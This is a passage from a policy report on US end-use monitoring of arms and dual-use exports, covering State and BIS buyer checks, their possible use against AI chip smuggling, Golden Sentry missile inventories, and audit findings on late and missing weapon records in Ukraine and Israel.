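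State recorded very little diversion. It documented no potential or actual diversion in fiscal 2019, 2021 or 2022. It recorded five unauthorized re-exports or retransfers in fiscal 2019, four in 2021, three in 2022 and four in 2024. State appears to use "diversion" narrowly in these reports, since many people would apply the word to any unauthorized transfer.

### Why the unfavorable rate is not a diversion rate

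State checks few licenses and deliberately chooses ones that look risky, so these figures do not mean that about 30 percent of US arms exports are diverted.

In fiscal 2021, by GAO's count, State began checks on 281 of 19,125 authorizations and requests, or about 1.5 percent. About 30 percent of the cases it closed that year were unfavorable. If the checks begun that year had the same rate, the share of all licenses that would fail a check is:

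overall rate = (0.015 × 0.30) + (0.985 × *r*)

Here *r* is the share of unchecked licenses that would have failed. The first term is about 0.45 percent, and the second depends almost entirely on *r*, which nobody knows. The overall rate would be under half a percent if *r* were zero and about 5.4 percent if *r* were 5 percent.

Officials presumably choose riskier cases than average, so *r* is probably below 30 percent. How far below depends on how well they spot risk, which can't be measured from the checks alone. Even a reliable overall rate would not measure diversion alone, because unfavorable findings also include unanswered letters and inadequate storerooms.

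Risk-based selection can also reinforce itself. An unfavorable check can put a company on the watch list, which makes another check more likely. A smuggler with a clean record and a plausible order may never attract attention. To estimate how many such cases it misses, State would have to check some licenses that raise no suspicion, ideally chosen at random.

Comparing two programs has similar problems, as the firearms figures in GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) show. State made 376 checks on firearms exports in fiscal 2017 through 2019, and 73 percent were favorable. In March 2020, control of most nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms moved to the Commerce Department. BIS made 310 firearms checks in fiscal 2021 through 2023, and 92 percent were favorable.

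The buyers didn't necessarily become more trustworthy. Most of State's cases included a pre-license check, which covers doubtful applicants whom officials haven't yet turned away. BIS mostly checked goods after shipment, when many of the worst applicants would already have been screened out. The two agencies also checked different regions, and State's figures included fully automatic weapons.

If the warning signs are any good, 390 targeted checks should catch more dishonest buyers than 390 random ones. But officials can't use the results of targeted checks to estimate how much diversion they are missing.

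### How BIS checks exports

BIS controls dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, along with some less sensitive military items. Like State, it checks buyers before and after export. In a pre-license check, officials assess whether the foreign company is genuine and suitable to receive the goods. In a post-shipment verification, they check whether the company is following the license conditions and export rules and whether it has passed the goods to anyone unauthorized.

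According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS sets criteria each year for choosing cases. Specialists then search pending license applications for companies to check before export. For checks after shipment, they search past licenses and the export records that companies file with US customs authorities, going back as far as five years.

The specialists first request documents from the exporter, the freight forwarder (a company that arranges shipping) or another party to the deal. If the paperwork doesn't resolve their concerns about a past export, they generally order a post-shipment verification. A US official, usually an export control officer, visits the foreign company and makes a recommendation. The specialist who opened the case then proposes a rating of favorable, unfavorable or unverified, which a supervisor must approve. An unfavorable rating can lead to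 an investigation. If BIS can't verify that a company is genuine, it can order another check or consider putting the company on its public Unverified List.

BIS's checks have two advantages over Blue Lantern's. Their standard procedure includes a visit, whereas an embassy can complete a Blue Lantern check by letter. They can also cover exports that needed no license, so BIS could in principle have visited Megaspeed in Singapore.

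Finding such a case would have been harder. Specialists look for unlicensed exports in records of shipments leaving the United States. A server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia would presumably not appear in those records, even though US export rules may still apply to its chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has recently increased the number of checks it completes. It completed 1,033 in fiscal 2013 and 1,089 in fiscal 2017, while the license applications it processed rose by 38 percent over the same period. In 2024 it completed more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries that year.

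Only 54 of those 1,840 checks took place before a license decision. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-license check for every 560 applications.

The bureau's account of these checks doesn't include the share that were unfavorable or separate figures for AI chips or data centers. The 92 percent favorable rate for firearms isn't a good substitute, because gun dealers and cloud companies pose different risks. Without a breakdown, Congress can't tell from the total whether BIS is visiting many of the buyers most likely to smuggle chips.

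### Weaknesses in BIS's selection and follow-up

The inspector general's 2020 audit also found that BIS couldn't tell whether its staff were following its own targeting criteria. Six of the seven specialists who chose cases described their methods to auditors, and these differed. Some searched licensed exports and others unlicensed ones, and their search periods ranged from the previous month to the previous three years. Auditors tested five of the criteria and found that the reason recorded for opening a case matched no more than 66 percent of the time.

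Some variation makes sense because smuggling differs by region. But the specialists hadn't written down their methods, so BIS could lose that knowledge when someone left. The lack of reliable records also made it hard to learn which warning signs led to bad buyers.

Follow-up could also be slow. Auditors found 27 cases in which officials had recorded the results of a visit but nobody had closed the case. Two dated from fiscal 2012. The government generally has five years to bring an enforcement action over an export violation, so BIS can lose its chance to act if it leaves a case open too long. BIS generally agreed with the audit's recommendations.

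BIS's original Validated End-User program let approved companies in China and India receive certain goods without individual licenses, in return for compliance obligations. The audit found that BIS made no on-site reviews of exports under that program in fiscal 2015 through 2017. Data Center Validated End-User status, the program's newer counterpart for AI chips, can also come with inspection rights. The earlier program shows that BIS can have such an arrangement for years without carrying out any on-site inspections.

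BIS and State help each other choose cases by sharing their watch lists, but they have at times done so without a current agreement. GAO found that their 2019 sharing agreement expired in November 2022 and that officials didn't notice for about two weeks. Staff kept exchanging data weekly, but the departments still had no new agreement in January 2025. The State bureau that coordinates reviews of Commerce license applications had no access to the arms watch list.

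### What the method could do for AI chips

Targeted checks are most useful before chips ship, when officials can still stop the sale. An inspector wouldn't need to understand AI to ask whether a company occupies its stated address, who owns it, where it will install the servers and how it will pay for them. A pre-license check on Megaspeed, which bought far more than its own cash could cover, might not have proved wrongdoing, but officials would probably have had to ask who was paying.

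BIS now has more opportunity to check buyers before it licenses exports, because its November 2026 rule means that many buyers in Singapore and Malaysia will appear on license applications. To use that opportunity, it would have to do far more pre-license checks than it does now. GAO reports that officials need to carry out each check within 14 days of the request.

Shell companies are harder to catch with a watch list than with a site visit. The alleged Supermicro scheme relied on what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls "cut-out companies" in Southeast Asia. A company registered last month won't match any name on a list, and a smuggler can replace it once it does. In other cases, BIS has responded by listing addresses. In 2024 it restricted exports to 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey that it linked to shell companies, which had allegedly diverted $130 million in goods, according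 to Troutman Pepper Locke. A smuggler can still avoid that restriction by using a new office, but not by changing the company's name.

Officials also have to check the right company. GAO notes that a check on a freight forwarder may confirm that it is passing goods on properly without establishing where they end up. AI servers can change hands several times, so a favorable check on a reseller would provide little evidence about the final data center. State allows only one end user per license, but BIS may allow several, so one chip license could require several visits.

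The size of chip orders could make this work more manageable. Two cases dominate the smuggling allegations that Epoch AI compiled. If that pattern holds more widely, BIS could cover a large share of the chips at risk by checking the biggest unfamiliar buyers first. But it may not hold, because prosecutors and journalists are more likely to notice a billion-dollar scheme than hundreds of small ones.

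A post-shipment visit can confirm only that the servers are in the building that day. A buyer could pass an inspection in March and send the servers to China in April, and BIS might not find out until another warning sign led it to open a new case.

Repeat visits would help, and a change of ownership could be one reason to make them. In fiscal 2019, State began using Blue Lantern to check certain foreign defense companies after another foreign entity acquired them, because a new owner can change who has access to American technology. Officials look at the company's management and security controls. State had made about 50 of these checks by the time of GAO's 2023 report. BIS could likewise return after a data center company is sold, even if the first visit went well. It could also return when an operator moves its servers or takes on a large new customer, if the license requires the operator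 to report such changes.

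## Inventories by serial number: Golden Sentry

Officials who run a Blue Lantern check may never return to the buyer, but under Golden Sentry the Defense Department must monitor a weapon from when the recipient takes ownership until the recipient disposes of it. The level of monitoring depends on the weapon. US staff can go years without looking at a particular tank, but they are supposed to see every Stinger missile once a year and check its serial number.

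Golden Sentry's rules are in chapter 8 of DSCA's Security Assistance Management Manual. US military staff at the embassy in the recipient's country do most of the work.

### Routine monitoring

Everything the United States transfers from government to government gets routine monitoring unless DSCA has put it in the stricter tier. In Ukraine, items under routine monitoring ranged from tanks and artillery to helmets and medical kits, according to GAO's *DOD Should Improve Data for Both Defense Article Delivery and End-Use Monitoring* (2024).

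The manual tells embassy staff to watch for misuse and unapproved transfers whenever their other duties bring them into contact with the recipient's forces. They must record at least one observation per quarter in a database. An observation can cover a single item or a group of items, according to GAO's work on surplus arms. An officer who visits an air base to discuss training and sees a row of American helicopters could therefore meet the requirement for that quarter by recording the sighting.

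*Chaque trimestre, les États-Unis vérifient au Maroc l'usage du matériel militaire américain* (2026), an article on the Moroccan news site Bladi.net, describes the form on which staff record what they saw, whether the recipient was using it as intended and whether they had trouble getting access. Officials tend to pick large items such as ships, aircraft and vehicles. In Morocco they made their check in every quarter of fiscal 2020 through 2024, which could have taken as few as 20 observations.

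Routine monitoring might reveal that a recipient has lent a frigate to a neighboring country, but it is unlikely to reveal that 200 rifles are missing from an armory, because nobody has to count them.

### Which weapons get enhanced monitoring

The enhanced tier covers far fewer types of equipment. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) lists them in 19 entries. Several are small enough for soldiers to carry, including Stinger missiles and gripstocks, Javelin antitank missiles and their launch units, Switchblade attack drones and portable night vision devices. The list also includes Tomahawk and Harpoon missiles, the THAAD missile defense system and encrypted communications equipment.

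The current list may differ. In April 2025, DSCA moved it from the public manual to a website that only people with a Defense Department access card can open (DSCA 2025).

To add an item, a military department sends DSCA a request signed by a general, an admiral or a senior civilian executive. DSCA and the State Department then decide. The manual tells the department to consider how much damage an unauthorized transfer could do in three respects:

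- an adversary could learn technical or intelligence secrets that give US forces an advantage
- the loss of built-in encryption could compromise US military communications
- terrorists or insurgents could get a weapon that is easy to carry and hide

The military departments must review each year whether their items still need enhanced monitoring. Officials can also apply enhanced monitoring to a single sale of an item that normally gets routine monitoring, which the manual calls "case unique" monitoring. For some sales, they also require US custody or electronic monitoring, and the buyer pays for these extra measures.

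An AI accelerator would fit these criteria poorly. The criteria concern weapons that contain secrets or that could cause harm if only a few were stolen, while chips matter mainly in the thousands. A program that tracked chips by serial number would need its own criteria for listing an item.

The strict tier is also not entirely uniform. The Defense Department keeps records of encrypted communications equipment in separate systems, and NATO members, Australia and New Zealand check this equipment themselves under their own rules.

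### One missile from shipment to disposal

When an allied army buys Stingers, the paperwork starts before any missiles ship. According to a DSCA process chart, the sales agreement gives the missiles a code that marks them for enhanced monitoring, and they automatically appear on a reconciliation report in the monitoring database once the agreement takes effect. Staff use the report, which is available through DSCA's web-based Security Cooperation Information Portal, to compare what the United States has transferred with what they have on record.

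The army's storage site must also pass an inspection before the missiles arrive. Inspectors from the responsible US military department compare the site with the Pentagon's physical security standards for arms and explosives. If it falls short, the army must fix the problem or add a substitute safeguard. Night vision devices are exempt from this certification, probably because soldiers carry them around. Instead, the recipient has a control plan for protecting, storing and accounting for them.

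Before shipping, the military department sends DSCA the serial numbers in a monthly delivery report, and DSCA's help desk enters them in the database. If the help desk never gets a missile's number, the missile won't appear on the list that inspectors later take to the depot, and they may not notice its absence.

Embassy staff then have 90 days from delivery to confirm by serial number that the missiles have arrived. If the missiles are already in permanent storage, the staff inspect the building on the same trip. They can inspect it later if the missiles are still at a customs warehouse.

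After that, staff must see every enhanced item in the country within a year of the last inventory. They use a checklist that DSCA and the military department wrote for that type of weapon, fill out one copy for each storage building and attach it to the database record. They also review the army's inventory records and check that any substitute safeguards are still in place.

The recipient may let staff put Golden Sentry seals on the containers. According to the manual, this reduces the work of later inventories, presumably because staff don't have to reopen a container if its seal is intact.

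Because US staff try to count everything, the results are easier to interpret than Blue Lantern's, which leave a much larger unchecked group to guess about. If staff find 990 of 1,000 missiles and the database is correct, ten are unaccounted for. But the count is annual, so if a thief takes a missile the day after an inventory and the army doesn't report it, almost a year could pass before an American looks for it.

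The gap between counts can be longer when a unit has deployed with its missiles or sent them for repair. Staff record the reason in the database and must count the missiles within 90 days of their return. The manual sets no limit on how long a deployment can last. For missiles under repair, staff must confirm with the repairer or the US program office that it has them. If the army takes its missiles to another country, the US embassy there can count them.

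Inspectors who find a problem formally notify the recipient and ask for a report within 60 days on how it is fixing the problem. They have 72 hours to tell DSCA and the military department about defects in a storage site, or about a site they didn't know was in use.

Embassy staff must report a missing missile immediately to the State Department, DSCA and the regional US military command. Within 30 days, they must send DSCA a written account from the recipient, covering any efforts to recover the missile and prevent another loss. The State Department investigates possible violations of the sales terms, but it relies mainly on the Defense Department to spot them, according to GAO's *State Department Should Improve Investigations and Reporting of Foreign Partners' End-Use Violations* (2025).

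The recipient also tells the embassy about missiles it has used in tests, training or combat, and staff mark them as expended. The manual asks for "timely" notice without giving a number of days. This reporting is a weak point because a fired missile leaves nothing to inspect. A corrupt officer could sell a missile and report it as fired, and the embassy might have only the army's records to check.

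If the army wants to scrap a missile instead, it needs the State Department's consent. Trained US staff must watch the army disable and dispose of the missile, and they should upload a certificate to the database. For routine items, US staff can accept the recipient's paperwork. If the army gives its missiles to another government with State's approval, the embassy sends DSCA the serial numbers and the date so that the missiles can be tracked under their new owner.

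### Visits from headquarters

Embassy staff who see the same officers every month may become reluctant to report them, or may fall behind on checks. The regional military commands are supposed to review the database every quarter for missed checks. DSCA also sends teams on Compliance Assessment Visits to examine a country's whole program.

A team assesses the embassy staff as well as the recipient. It reads their records, visits storage sites and counts a selection of weapons, then gives each party one of four ratings: outstanding, satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory. The embassy has 90 days from receiving the report to explain in writing what it has done about the findings.

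DSCA publishes a two-year plan for these visits at the start of each fiscal year. It chooses countries based partly on intelligence about the risk of transfers, the recipient's record, the embassy's record and political stability in the region. It also considers whether one trip can cover several countries.

Recipients know about the visits in advance. DSCA tells the embassy 90 days ahead which weapons it wants to see. Twenty days later, the embassy sends back a draft itinerary and can suggest adding or dropping items. Fifteen days before the team arrives, the embassy confirms access to each site with the recipient. This notice gives a careless army time to tidy its storeroom and update its records, but an army that had sold a missile would have more trouble replacing it, because the team brings the serial numbers.

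When travel is difficult, DSCA can do the assessment remotely, though this is less thorough, according to the manual. DSCA also has a faster procedure, called a focused verification, which its director can order if intelligence suggests that a recipient is breaking its agreement. The order specifies which weapons to inspect, where they are and the deadline for finishing. US staff still have to arrange foreign travel in the usual way.

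### When inspectors can't go

This system relied on peacetime travel, as DSCA acknowledged in *Conducting End Use Monitoring in a Hostile Environment* (2022). The December memorandum, issued ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, let recipients report on their own weapons when Americans couldn't safely visit.

Under the procedure, the most reliable count takes place before the weapons enter the war zone, when US staff check every enhanced item by serial number, for instance at a logistics hub in a neighboring country. The 2022 memorandum required this check only "when conditions allow". The current manual drops that qualification and lets trained contractors and local embassy employees do the count if a senior official at the regional command endorses them in writing and the ambassador agrees.

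Once the weapons are inside the country, the recipient's forces can take over the inventories if DSCA approves. The regional command must first explain in writing why the normal rules won't work. The recipient must sign a document describing how it will report, and a control plan for each type of enhanced item it received as aid. It needs the control plans because donated weapons don't come with the standard sales terms.

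The recipient can submit barcode scans, inventory lists, loss reports or the receipts that soldiers sign when they take a weapon. Each record needs a description, a serial number, a date and the weapon's status. Staff enter these items in the database as "Observed by Partner Nation" to distinguish them from items an American has seen.

Ukraine agreed that its forces would count night vision devices twice a year and all other enhanced items every quarter, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. They would also report lost or destroyed equipment within four days. The schedule called for Ukrainian soldiers to count Javelins four times as often as American staff would in peacetime.

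Scanners made that schedule more realistic. In September 2022, DSCA trained ten Ukrainian and American staff to use them, and wider use began that November. Before that, people wrote serial numbers on paper receipts. Scans go first to a contractor's online system and then to the Defense Department's database. This saves copying but adds a transfer that can go wrong. The inventories still fell well behind schedule.

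The drawback of self-reporting is that the army under inspection supplies the evidence. A scanner reduces copying errors, but the American receiving the file still has to trust that the soldier scanned a missile and not a loose label. The storage checks are also weaker, because the military departments don't have to certify sites in a war zone.

An ambassador or military commander can also declare an area too dangerous for staff, but this doesn't let the recipient take over the count. With DSCA's permission, embassy staff mark the items there as unavailable for security reasons. Only DSCA's director can declare a hostile environment that changes the monitoring rules.

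### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Recent arms-transfer reforms changed how weapons enter the enhanced tier and who oversees the program, but left the inventory cycle largely unchanged. In January 2024, the inspector general described the same 90-day and annual counts.

In November 2025, the defense secretary ordered DSCA moved from the department's policy branch to its acquisition branch in the memorandum *Unifying Arms Transfer and Security Cooperation Enterprise* (2025). The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced on February 10, 2026, that the move was complete. Michael Duffey, who heads the acquisition branch, said the move would "increase and accelerate" weapons deliveries to allies. DSCA's jobs of managing arms sales and monitoring were already in tension, but the agency now answers to an official whose stated priority is faster delivery.

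Four days before that announcement, President Trump signed an executive order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), that gave the department 90 days to write clear criteria for enhanced monitoring. The order says this will help reduce the risk of diversion, but the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), presents the review of the criteria as a way to cut delays and bureaucracy. According to the Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*, the order's instructions in this area mostly imply less regulation.

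DSCA issued the criteria in May 2026, in *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026). The manual now contains them, along with the requirement for a senior signature. DSCA says the criteria strengthen the program. They also make it harder to add a weapon to the list, and because the list is no longer public, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has shrunk. DSCA says a further revision in August, *Chapter 8 End Use Monitoring Administrative and Clarification Updates* (2026), made no policy changes.

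The executive order also required State, Defense and Commerce to set up a group to coordinate their end-use monitoring. The order doesn't mention AI chips, but BIS is part of Commerce, so the group could give the officials who check chip buyers a regular way to learn from those who inventory missiles.

### What the inventory depends on

A serial-number inventory works only if the number stays with the item. A Stinger is the same missile from delivery until somebody fires or destroys it. Equipment is harder to track if its owner takes it apart. Under the manual, removing parts counts as disposal, which requires the State Department's consent, if the parts leave the control of the ministry that owns them or go to a use other than national defense.

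Inspectors also need to know where the items are. Missiles suit the system because armies can store them in a few guarded buildings until they need them. Night vision devices are harder to count because they are most useful when soldiers wear them in the field. The rules for deployed items partly address this by letting inspectors wait until the items return.

Finally, the system depends on the recipient government keeping its promise to open its depots. If it does, US staff can confirm that it still has the missiles, though not how it used the ones it fired. If it won't give a DSCA team the credentials to enter its sites, the team can't do the count, and the manual calls for an unfavorable report.

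## What audits of the weapons inventories found

The rules for sensitive weapons call for annual counts by serial number, but the Defense Department has often missed them. The department's inspector general and GAO have audited inventories in Ukraine, Israel, Lebanon and elsewhere. They found four kinds of failure:

- a late count, when nobody has checked an item on schedule
- a wrong record, when the database gives the wrong date, place or status for an item
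- an item never entered, which is missing from the list that inspectors use
- a lost item, which the recipient no longer has because of battle damage, theft, capture or carelessness

### Late counts in Ukraine

In a January 2024 report, the DoD Office of Inspector General assessed how far the department had followed its own monitoring policy in Ukraine. Between January and July 2023, its evaluators interviewed officials, visited logistics hubs in a neighboring country and compared the monitoring database with barcode scanner records.

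As of June 2, 2023, the United States and its allies had given Ukraine about $1.7 billion worth of items that require enhanced monitoring. Inventories were late for 60 percent of these items. The late items were worth just over $1 billion, or 59 percent of the total value. The database marks an item as late if it misses its initial 90-day inventory or an annual one.

The share of items overdue to be counted had already fallen from 87 percent in February 2023 to 56 percent by July 12. On that date, however, 30 percent of the items were overdue because nobody had ever counted them, before or after delivery.

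To find out who was counting the weapons, the evaluators drew two random samples from the database. One covered items of all types that staff added between October 2022 and early February 2023. The other covered reusable launchers (Stinger gripstocks and Javelin launch units) that staff added before the scanners came into use.

| Who counted the item | 174 items of all types | 129 reusable launchers |
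|---|---|---|
| US staff at a logistics hub | 47 | 1 |
| US staff in Ukraine | 15 | 7 |
| Ukrainian forces | 73 | 0 |
| Nobody | 39 | 121 |

Nobody had counted any of the 68 launchers (gripstocks) in the sample. This is more troubling than the result for missiles, because soldiers may have fired a missing missile, but a launcher should still exist unless somebody has lost or destroyed it.

Most of the causes were practical. The US embassy in Kyiv closed for several months in 2022, and DSCA had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone until that December. Weapons often reached the front within days of entering Ukraine, and officials said nobody could count them safely there. Ukrainian forces had ten scanners, all at logistics sites behind the front. The US also had too few staff.

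The department's acting policy chief objected to the finding that the department couldn't fully account for the weapons, and argued that the United States could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was following the rules on use, transfer and security. The policy chief also argued that perfectly accurate, real-time inventories weren't practicable in a war. The law requires only "reasonable assurance", and only "to the extent practicable", so the dispute was partly about how much checking meets that standard.

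### Why a late count isn't evidence of diversion

When an inventory is late, nobody has recently confirmed where the item is, but the item isn't necessarily missing. The evaluators did not investigate whether anyone had diverted weapons, which was outside their scope. Criminal investigators from the same office were pursuing such allegations separately.

Many overdue items had an innocent explanation. Ukrainian forces reported how many missiles they had fired but not the serial numbers, so US staff couldn't tell which missiles to take off the list. Thousands of spent weapons stayed listed as active in the database and became overdue. The database also miscalculated due dates, so it may have marked some items as overdue when they weren't and missed others that were.

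*Ukraine* (2024), a March GAO report on deliveries and monitoring, states that as of October 2023 Defense Department officials had no credible evidence that anyone had diverted advanced American weapons from Ukraine. But DSCA's central list of alleged violations was unreliable. It included about 25 cases of battle losses, which officials later said didn't belong there. It also left out a press allegation that DSCA knew about. The Associated Press had reported that this allegation was baseless, but staff could have omitted a true one in the same way.

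Late counts still weaken assurance because a loss can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose a thief takes a missile at a random moment between two annual counts, and the army doesn't report it. An inspector will find out six months later on average, or twelve months later if the second count is a year late. By then the missile may be in another country, and the soldiers who guarded it may have moved to another unit.

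Staff could count weapons in depots but not at the front, where soldiers were most likely to lose them and the enemy was most likely to capture them. Officials therefore couldn't assume that the late items were as safe as the ones staff had counted.

Ukraine needed its missiles for its survival, which makes large-scale diversion less likely, but inventories exist so that officials don't have to rely on assumptions about the recipient's motives.

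### How the late share fell to 12 percent

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), conducted between February and August 2024, found that the share of items that were late fell from 60 percent in June 2023 to 12 percent in May 2024. Over the same period, the total value of the weapons grew from $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion. The items still late were worth about $200 million, or roughly 8 percent of that total.

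Ukraine's quarterly reports on its own weapons gave the defense office at the US embassy information on thousands of items that its staff hadn't been able to see. The staff compared each report with the US database and corrected the differences. Some serial numbers in the Ukrainian reports weren't in the database at all, including those of night vision devices that had come from US stocks.

Part of the improvement came from updating records rather than finding weapons. When Ukraine reported the serial numbers of items it had fired or lost, US staff marked those items inactive, and they no longer counted as late. Almost half of the fired, lost or destroyed items in the report for the first quarter of 2024 dated from before November 2023. Marking items inactive made the database more accurate, but US staff still had to take Ukraine's word for what had happened to them.

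Some of the older weapons may never be accounted for. Two-thirds of the items still overdue for inventory in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and nobody had counted 91 percent of those since their transfer. More than half of the uncounted items were expendable, including Javelin and Stinger missiles. The evaluators judged that Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of them, and embassy staff agreed. This is plausible, but no records confirm it.

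Self-reporting also produced mistakes. Ukrainian forces listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired, and later reported that they still had them. Staff found the errors by comparing successive reports, which is an argument for frequent reporting. These errors were easy to catch because the items reappeared in later reports, but a missile that someone had sold and reported as fired would not reappear.

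GAO had already warned that department staff discussed the wartime procedure at weekly meetings but, as of October 2023, had never formally evaluated whether it met its goals. The department agreed to GAO's recommendation to evaluate it, and in April 2025 promised more information by July. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

The inspector general's follow-up doesn't fully fill this gap. Evaluators watched US staff visit one Ukrainian logistics site, but they relied mainly on comparing Ukrainian reports with US records. In describing their methods, they don't mention independently recounting the weapons that Ukraine said it had.

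Of the 13 other US embassy offices the evaluators interviewed in Europe and Canada, 11 still favored using self-reporting in peacetime, partly because it would save time and money. The DoD Office of Inspector General said the department should first study the risks. Even with self-reporting, US staff would have to inspect storage sites and check some of the weapons themselves.

### Wrong records

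In the 2023 sample of 174 items, the database had the wrong date for the next count of 73. For example, eight air-to-air missiles were all listed as last inventoried on December 10, 2022, but the database scheduled the next count 364 days later for five of them and 461 days later for the other three. Outside the sample, evaluators noticed due dates in 1970 and 2043.

The database had two faults. DSCA officials explained that it gave items a general category code, which made them all due on the same day regardless of when staff had last counted them. It also worked correctly only if staff entered an item before counting it. In Ukraine they often counted first, and the database then required another initial count within 90 days instead of an annual count.

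The department had known about the first fault for years. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, GAO found it in a December 2019 review of equipment in Lebanon, where it had made some inspections late. The department agreed to base due dates on the last inspection, but did not plan to finish the change until September 2023. DSCA at first rejected a recommendation to correct the second fault, saying the database already scheduled annual counts properly.

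Delivery records were inconsistent because the military services defined "delivered" differently. The services enter their own deliveries in DSCA's official record of weapons that the President sends from US stocks. GAO found that the Army recorded a delivery as soon as the weapons left its storage sites, possibly weeks before they arrived. The Navy recorded it when they reached a port overseas, while the Marine Corps waited for confirmation that Ukraine had them. The Air Force had no standard method as of June 2023. DSCA considered a weapon delivered only when Ukrainian officials took possession.

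GAO tested these records by comparing 135 entries with a list of high-priority shipments that US European Command still considered incomplete. The official record showed 71 of the 135, or 53 percent, as fully delivered, although the command was still waiting for confirmation. GAO then chose 12 of these entries and asked staff at the transfer site in Poland to find the receipts. The staff could confirm only four transfers, and the quantity in each differed from the official record. They couldn't tell whether the other eight shipments had arrived.

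GAO took its entries from a list of shipments that were already in doubt, so it was likely to find disagreements. Its result therefore doesn't mean that half of all delivery records were wrong. But the test casts doubt on the official figure that 92 percent of the weapons by value had arrived as of October 3, 2023.

Records for newly purchased weapons were less complete. The services had no delivery information for 56 of the 118 purchase cases that GAO examined.

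Officials use delivery data as a starting point for end-use monitoring, so a false delivery record can send inspectors looking for a weapon that never arrived. DSCA clarified its definition of delivery in June 2024.

### Weapons missing from the database

The 60 percent figure for Ukraine left out weapons that staff never entered in the database, because only recorded weapons could be counted as late. The missing weapons were some of those that monitors knew least about.

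The worst case in the January 2024 report involved Stinger gripstocks. As of February 2023, the database lacked more than half of those that Ukraine had received. The Army had emailed DSCA's help desk the serial numbers for one batch in March 2022, but the staff overlooked the message and entered the numbers only in May 2023, after the evaluators had asked the Army for its records. Other gripstocks were missing from the database because nobody had entered the results of paper inventories from early in the war.

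The DoD Office of Inspector General asked DSCA to give the help desk formal responsibility for entering scanner data. DSCA refused, saying that the help desk was an email address staffed by a limited number of contractors. The evaluators replied that these contractors already did most of the updating and were the only people who could upload inventories in bulk.

Other offices contributed to the problem. The Air Force office in charge of one type of air-to-air missile had sent DSCA no serial numbers for Ukraine because it didn't know it had to. Normally the help desk would know about a weapon before anyone scanned it, but it often learned that a weapon existed only from a scan in Ukraine or at a hub.

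This had improved by 2024. In a new sample of 141 items that hadn't come through another country, DSCA staff had entered 137 within 45 days of transfer, and 100 of those within a week.

A larger gap concerned weapons under routine monitoring, which US staff don't have to count individually. The department had sent Ukraine at least $10 billion worth, but DSCA's monitoring database held no records for those that came from US stocks. Officials told GAO that they could follow most major weapons systems through a remote maintenance center in Poland, but the center presumably wouldn't help them track smaller weapons such as rifles.

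### Weapons that other countries passed on

American weapons that other countries had bought and then donated to Ukraine were especially hard to trace. After the State Department approves such a transfer, US staff are supposed to move any items that require enhanced monitoring from the donor's list to Ukraine's.

GAO examined these transfers in *Ukraine* (August 2024), which has the same main title as the March report. As of April 2024, State had authorized 217 transfers to Ukraine by more than 26 donors. Neither State nor the Defense Department verified that the weapons arrived. State also didn't consistently tell the Defense Department what it had approved, so defense officials often learned of a transfer only when the weapons reached Ukraine, if at all.

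The DoD Office of Inspector General checked a sample of 175 donated items and found that 52 of them, or 30 percent, had no count on record. Only 54 had a count from the time of transfer, including one of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample. Staff had entered 50 of the 175 items only after Ukrainian forces had counted them or the paperwork had arrived.

Some donor governments dealt directly with the State Department and left out the US military staff in their capitals. Of 13 embassy offices in donor countries, nine took no part in decisions about transfers, and only two were consistently told when weapons shipped. The State Department used to send its authorizations to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), but State officials said they stopped because the documents introduced errors into the database.

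Listing weapons based on transfer authorizations could create false records. In September 2023, staff added a batch of Stinger missiles and gripstocks to Ukraine's list after the State Department approved the transfer. Eight months later, 99 percent of them had not been counted. A US office in the donor country then told the evaluators that it believed the weapons had never left that country. Ukraine may therefore have appeared late in counting missiles it never received.

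### Lost weapons

Ukraine was slow to report losses. Between October 2022 and mid-February 2023, its forces sent five reports covering 44 night vision devices that were lost or beyond repair. On average, the reports arrived about eight months after the loss, despite the agreed four-day limit.

The DoD Office of Inspector General published a separate evaluation of losses in June 2024 and summarized it in its December follow-up. Loss reports from March 2022 to November 2023 covered $62.2 million worth of enhanced items. That was less than 4 percent of the value Ukraine had received, but it excludes unreported losses.

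When Ukraine loses a launcher, capture is much more serious than destruction because it could reveal the launcher's technology to Russia. US European Command didn't consistently analyze the loss reports, and evaluators recommended that it review them for signs of capture. The recommendation was still open in October 2024.

As of February 2025, the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign partners may have violated US terms, such as through unauthorized transfers. These incidents are distinct from confirmed losses. US military staff at embassies had detected many of them, according to GAO.

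### Israel

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) next examined how well enhanced monitoring worked in another country at war. In November 2024, DoD had records for only 44 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza, according to *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025). This isn't directly comparable with the 60 percent late share in Ukraine, because that figure covers only items already in the database.

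As in Ukraine, weapons moved faster than inspectors could count them. Between October 2023 and April 2024, officials couldn't track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because much of the equipment was already in use in military operations. Most of these munitions probably didn't need enhanced monitoring, which mainly covers expensive missiles and specialized equipment. The public version of the audit redacts which weapons the missing records concern, as The Jerusalem Post also notes.

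The war can't fully explain the problem, because almost a third of the items lacked records before it began. Auditors also found that US Central Command and DSCA had not adequately overseen the program in Israel. The auditors recommended that Central Command inspect the responsible US office, in person or remotely, during fiscal 2026, and Noury reports that it agreed.

### Problems before the wars

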